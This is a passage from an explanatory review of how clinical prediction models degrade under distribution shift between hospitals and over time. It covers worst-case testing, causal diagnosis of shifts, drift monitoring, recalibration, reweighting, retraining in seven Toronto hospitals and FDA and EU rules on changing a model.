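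A more demanding benchmark might not settle which method is best either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that existing benchmarks for shortcuts rank methods differently, and that some aren't valid tests. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in the new one rose together when labels were mostly right, but one rose as the other fell when many labels were wrong and the models had fitted them exactly. Medical labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports contain many such errors.

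This criticism of the fourth premise weakens the claim that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show that harmful reversals are common in medicine. If such reversals are rare, a benchmark with few of them is a fair measure of average performance, though it measures the worst case poorly.

### When to prefer worst-case protection

If developers know of no particular mechanism that will change, they should normally use all the inputs that will be available and reliable at the new hospital. None of the evidence above supports removing inputs merely because they don't cause the outcome. Protection against shift is worth considering when someone can name an input whose link with the outcome depends on local practice, and can describe a realistic hospital where that link would disappear or reverse.

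The decision then depends on how likely such a hospital is and how much harm errors would do there. In the blood test example, the model without the test order has the lower average error if more than about 25% of hospitals have the reversed pattern and the rest resemble the training hospital. If the developer counts an error at a reversed hospital as three times as serious, the threshold falls to about 10%.

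Errors deserve more weight when they are dangerous and hard to notice. If a model rates asthmatics with pneumonia as safe to send home, patients could die before anyone had enough data on deaths to detect the fault. Average accuracy is the better guide for a model that predicts tomorrow's demand for beds, because staff will notice its errors within days and can correct the model.

A model protected against the worst case also has to be useful. In the I-SPEC experiment, guarding against 12 shifts instead of two made the model rank patients much worse at every hospital. If the only stable option is to predict close to the average risk for everyone, it would be better to restrict the model to hospitals whose practice resembles the training hospital's, or not to use it. If an unrecorded cause of the outcome probably varies between hospitals, removing inputs may offer no worst-case protection.

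A few patients with known outcomes from the new hospital can change which model a developer should choose. Kostin and colleagues studied linear models for which causal knowledge suggests several possibly stable sets of inputs. A developer can fit one model per set to the old data and use the new patients only to choose between them. The number of new patients needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the best candidate and the next, so halving the difference doubles the number (simple cross-validation may need four times as many). With fewer patients, no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Large shifts tend to create large differences between candidates, so a small sample is most useful when the wrong choice would do the most damage.

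## Testing for shift before deployment and correcting for it afterwards

A developer choosing between an ordinary model and a stable one wants to know how much worse each would do at a hospital that differs in a particular way. External validation at one more hospital doesn't answer this. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The drop might have come from differences in patients, treatment or record-keeping, or from a shortcut the model had learned. The two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though each calls for a different repair and gives a different forecast for a third hospital.

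A good score is just as hard to interpret, because the second hospital may resemble the first. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that testing on more datasets helps only if the datasets are diverse and someone can describe how they differ. Collecting data from hospitals that differ in planned ways would be more informative but is often too expensive or impossible.

### The worst case under a named shift

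The method Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria published in 2021 uses only data from patients the developer already has. A reviewer first defines the shift by specifying which variables may change (W) and which keep their distribution (Z). For a change in test ordering, W is the decision to order the test and Z is the facts doctors base it on. The reviewer then sets the size of the shift as a fraction q of the patients, and the method finds the group of that size on which the model performs worst. The group must be selected only by patients' values of W and Z, and must have the same distribution of Z as the full data.

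In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients, and q is one half. The second-to-last column shows which patients the method would select if only test ordering can change, and the last column shows which it would select if the whole mix of patients can change.

| | Patients | Model's error rate | Chosen, test ordering may change | Chosen, any input may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
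| Young, tested | 100 | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Young, not tested | 900 | 2% | 400 | 0 |
| Old, tested | 300 | 10% | 300 | 300 |
| Old, not tested | 700 | 5% | 200 | 600 |
| Error rate in the group | | 5.2% | 6.8% | 8.0% |

If only test ordering may change, the method has to select 500 patients from each age group. It selects every tested patient and fills the remaining places with untested patients. The share of tested patients rises from 20% to 40%, and the error rate rises from 5.2% to 6.8%. Without the age requirement, 90% of the patients in the worst half are old, so its error rate of 8.0% reflects the effects of both age and testing.

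In general, the method calculates

$$R_q=\max_h\ \frac1q\,E\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=q$$

Here μ is the model's expected error for patients with given values of W and Z, and h is the share of those patients selected. No kind of patient can become more than twice as common as in the original data when q = 1/2, or more than ten times as common when q = 1/10.

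μ isn't known exactly, so the method estimates it by fitting a second model to predict the first model's errors. Flexible models give biased estimates, so Subbaswamy and colleagues derive a correction that also gives valid confidence intervals under stated conditions. The estimate becomes noisier as q shrinks, and it may be too optimistic when q is very small, because the second model tends to smooth over rare groups with many errors.

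Their medical example was a random forest that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. The data came from 278,947 visits to Hospital A, 2.1% of them with sepsis, and the researchers evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. Hospital A ordered laboratory tests for 11% of patients, while Hospital B, in the same network and with similar patients, ordered them for 23%. At q = 0.39, the worst group at Hospital A also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy in that group roughly matched its actual accuracy at Hospital B, so the researchers could have forecast the drop in accuracy without Hospital B's data.

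Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared this ordinary model with a stable one, built with the Graph Surgery Estimator to withstand changes in test ordering. The stable model held up better as the shift grew, but its advantage was statistically significant only at q = 0.1 or below. Doubling the ordering rate, roughly the difference between the two hospitals, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy only slightly. The ordinary model also beat qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on each of its own worst groups. It did worst where doctors tested widely instead of selectively. The researchers suggest putting such findings on a "warning label" for the model's users.

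Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a small drop in accuracy could hide many missed cases. A reviewer could repeat the analysis with an error measure that gives missed cases more weight. At q = 0.1, the worst group would contain only about 21 patients with sepsis. The analysis held only demographics and disease status fixed. Doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so a group with more tests may also contain sicker patients, and the estimate would then mix the effects of testing and illness severity.

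*Towards Rigorously Tested & Reliable Machine Learning for Health* (Oberst, 2023) develops methods to estimate a model's worst-case performance under changes that experts consider plausible.

### Locating a shift with a small sample

Once the new hospital can supply some patients with known outcomes, a modeller can look for the shift that has actually occurred. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, test each part of a causal graph separately:

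1. Draw a causal graph of the inputs, the outcome and patient characteristics such as age and sex.
2. For each variable, weight the patients so that its direct causes have the same distribution in the old and new data.
3. Test whether the variable's weighted average still differs. If it does, add an arrow from the environment to that variable.

The weights keep a shift in one variable from looking like a shift in another. If the new patients are older, conditions of old age will be more common among them even when the rate at each age is the same. After weighting by age, any remaining difference must come from something else. An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so the researchers instead test the output of a model trained on the old data.

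They first applied this to a network that recognises 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from photographs. The training data came from a remote dermatology service in two American states, and the new data were 1,843 cases from Colombia. Accuracy differed between age groups by about one percentage point in the American data and about 13 points in the Colombian data. The tests found shifts in all three parts of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex, and the images differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. In one group of older women, for example, cases typically had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

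The second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The tests detected shifts in patients' age and sex, their other illnesses and their treatments. They detected no shift in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay beyond what changes in those variables' causes would explain. The model didn't include the reason for admission, which probably affected nearly all of these variables.

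This diagnosis explained why a correction that worked in the general units failed in the cardiac units. The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to equalise its error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7% to 0.8%, but the same adjustment widened the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4%. Choosing stable inputs wouldn't have worked either, because there were so many arrows from the environment that no usable input met the conditions for the model's fairness to carry over.

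The tests are better at finding shifts than at ruling them out. A test on a small sample can miss a real difference, and one that compares averages will miss a change that doesn't affect the average. Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a variable is invariant because it passes. Their conclusions also depend on the causal graph, as with any causal method.

### Changed inputs and lost performance

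After deployment, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs, its performance or both. It can check inputs immediately, but it has to wait for outcomes to measure performance. Monitoring inputs alone may flag harmless changes and miss a harmful change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, if the inputs themselves stay the same.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A network predicted which of 14 findings each image showed. To detect changed inputs, the researchers compressed each image to 512 numbers, appended the network's 14 outputs, and tested whether these numbers had the same distribution in recent images as in earlier ones. This test detected the arrival of covid-19 and, with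 some delay, the end of the first wave, although the network's average AUROC barely changed.

The researchers conclude that monitoring performance is a poor substitute for monitoring the inputs. The AUROC covered only 14 findings, and covid wasn't one of them, so it couldn't have measured how the network handled the new disease. A hospital that cares only about those 14 findings, though, could equally conclude that covid did no harm to the network's performance and the alarm was unnecessary.

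Detection also depended on sample size. When the researchers replaced part of a sample with X-rays from men only, the test detected the change in a sample of 4,000 images once 40% had been replaced, but never detected it in a sample of 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Some groups were easier to detect than others. Replacing 5% of the images with X-rays from patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%.

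Input monitoring can also show that the sample used for a performance check no longer matches the patients. Suppose a hospital tests a model each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients, and the model is wrong for 5% of the men and 20% of the women, an overall error rate of 6.5%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true error rate will be 18.5%, but the monthly check will still show 6.5% unless someone changes the sample.

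That mistake is easy to correct because hospitals record sex. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains that the relevant characteristics are often unmeasured or unknown. For example, a developer may validate an eye-screening program on a varied set of images, but hospitals may use it mostly where image quality is low.

Detecting a shift also doesn't show how to correct for it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues make this point in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* and propose a method for identifying the type of shift in medical images without labels. Finlayson and colleagues rely more on people. They recommend that a committee of clinicians and technical staff be told about changes in advance, and that doctors and nurses report predictions that look wrong. This table gives some of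 their suggestions.

| What has changed | How staff might notice | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the disease | Monitoring diagnoses and calibration | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Scanner or laboratory test | Notice from the department concerned | Check the outputs, then retrain or tune |
| Record software | Comparing inputs and outputs before and after | Correct the mapping of variables, or retrain |
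| Standard treatment | Doctors see risks that are too high or too low | Retrain on records from after the change |
| Test-ordering habits | Notice from clinical departments | Redefine the inputs, retrain, or use a stable model |
| Definition of the disease | Notice of new guidelines | Retrain or redesign |

### Recalibration and reweighting

Recalibration is the smallest repair that uses outcomes. It keeps the old model and adjusts its predicted odds:

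$$\log(\text{odds}_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\log(\text{odds}_{\text{old}})$$

Changing only a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and changing b makes the predicted risks more or less extreme. Recalibration needs far fewer patients than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't repair a model that ranks them wrongly.

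The earlier pneumonia example shows the limit of this correction. At the second hospital, which sent fewer patients with asthma to intensive care, 17% of them died, as did 8.8% of the other patients. The old model predicted 6.5% and 8.8%. Choosing *a* to match the total number of deaths raises these predictions to about 11% and 15%, which is still too low for patients with asthma and now too high for everyone else.

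Reweighting patients from older records, the method described earlier for covariate shift, can help while new records are scarce. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, applied a version of it to the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015. They predicted heart failure and stroke from American insurance claims for patients with coronary artery disease. They first converted the old codes to new ones with an official table, but the frequencies of some diagnoses still jumped at the switch. They therefore weighted the patients from before the switch so that their code frequencies, and the average of a compressed representation of their histories, matched those of patients from October to December 2015.

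The researchers tested reweighting on patients from 2016 onwards, with six kinds of neural network, two diseases and three prediction periods. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve in all 36 comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. Without reweighting, the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. Guessing would have scored 0.5, because the researchers had selected equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. The weak predictions suggest that diagnosis codes contained limited information about these outcomes, whichever code system the hospital used.

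Old data were still useful. In predicting heart failure within a year, a network trained on about three months of new records had an AUROC of 0.58, while one trained on more than three years of reweighted old records had an AUROC of 0.66. The other five comparisons also favoured the old records. Most of this benefit probably came from the larger number of patients, because weighting added little in the first experiment, but Lee and colleagues didn't include unweighted old records in this comparison.

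### Retraining in seven Toronto hospitals

Retraining refits some or all of a model's parameters on newer data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes evidence that models trained on older clinical data do worse than those trained on recent data. The hard part is deciding when to retrain and how much old data to keep.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect shift and correct for it, using records from 2010 to August 2020 for 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their shift detector compared the network's outputs on old and new patients, so it needed no data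 on which patients had died.

The detector found shifts between younger and older patients and for patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, but not between men and women. Models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. Among patients aged 65 or over, using a community-hospital model at academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05.

Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart muscle damage, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, the number of D-dimer tests (used to look for blood clots) and BNP tests (used to look for heart failure) changed. The detector flagged both changes, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. So a seemingly minor change in how often staff order a test can reduce a model's performance more than a switch to a new version of the test.

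The detector found no shift for the pandemic as a whole. When the researchers compared 14 days of patients at a time, it flagged April 2020, during the first wave.

The researchers then simulated updating the network from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating when the detector raised an alarm worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings used the latest 60 days of data, partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes, and compared 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Training for longer led to overfitting and "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned from earlier patients.

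The paper reports that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the network unchanged. This is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged network would have had at most 0.56, little better than chance. The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.87 for the unchanged network in the main diagnostic groups. It is plausible that updating helped, but the 0.44 may be a misprint and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the benefit. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings using the same months in which they measured the gain, which would favour updating.

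The figures from the comparison between hospitals are more believable. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more (0.05) from a model first trained on community data alone. But further training on increasing amounts of community data steadily worsened the network's performance at academic hospitals. A vendor that updates one shared model for its newest customers may therefore worsen its performance for existing ones. If the vendor gives each hospital its own version instead, every version has to be tested and monitored.

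### When updating fails

Updating a model is slow if outcomes arrive late. Outcomes for a model of two-week risk of death arrive unusually quickly, but a hospital updating a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk would have to wait ten years for complete outcomes in this year's patients. Lee and colleagues' weights need only the new patients' codes, so a hospital could calculate them before it knows who develops heart failure, but it would need those outcomes to check whether the weights helped.

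There may also be too few outcomes to recalibrate reliably. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and 2% of them die, it records about 20 deaths. With 20 observed deaths, the true monthly death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, so even recalibrating the average risk on one month's data could make calibration worse. Collecting the 200 outcomes suggested earlier for a precise calibration curve would take ten months, and clinical practice might change again in that time.

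A larger sample doesn't help if using the model has changed the data it is retrained on. In the earlier example of extra care for high-risk patients, retraining could lead doctors to withdraw the care that was saving lives. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of updating, but their simulation couldn't reveal one because it used past records, in which no doctor had acted on the model's predictions. To update safely, the hospital needs records of who got the extra care and why, or a comparison group like the one described earlier.

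These failures are the best practical reason to use a stable model. If the developer declared the shift that occurs, the model can protect patients during the months before there are enough outcomes to update it. The hospital can still recalibrate it once reliable outcomes are available.

### Rules on changing a model

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to seek approval for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer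 can make those changes without a new submission. A plan could cover recalibration at each new hospital, for example, but it wouldn't permit unplanned retraining in response to an unexpected shift.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime, whether or not the model changes. The EU's AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does, although its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to medical devices. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first one. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

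Both sets of rules make it easier to update a model for shifts the developer expected, the same shifts a stable model can guard against. Keeping a model fixed avoids the need for permission to retrain it, but it still needs monitoring for shifts the developer did not expect. If one occurs, the manufacturer may have to restrict or withdraw the model while preparing and testing a change.
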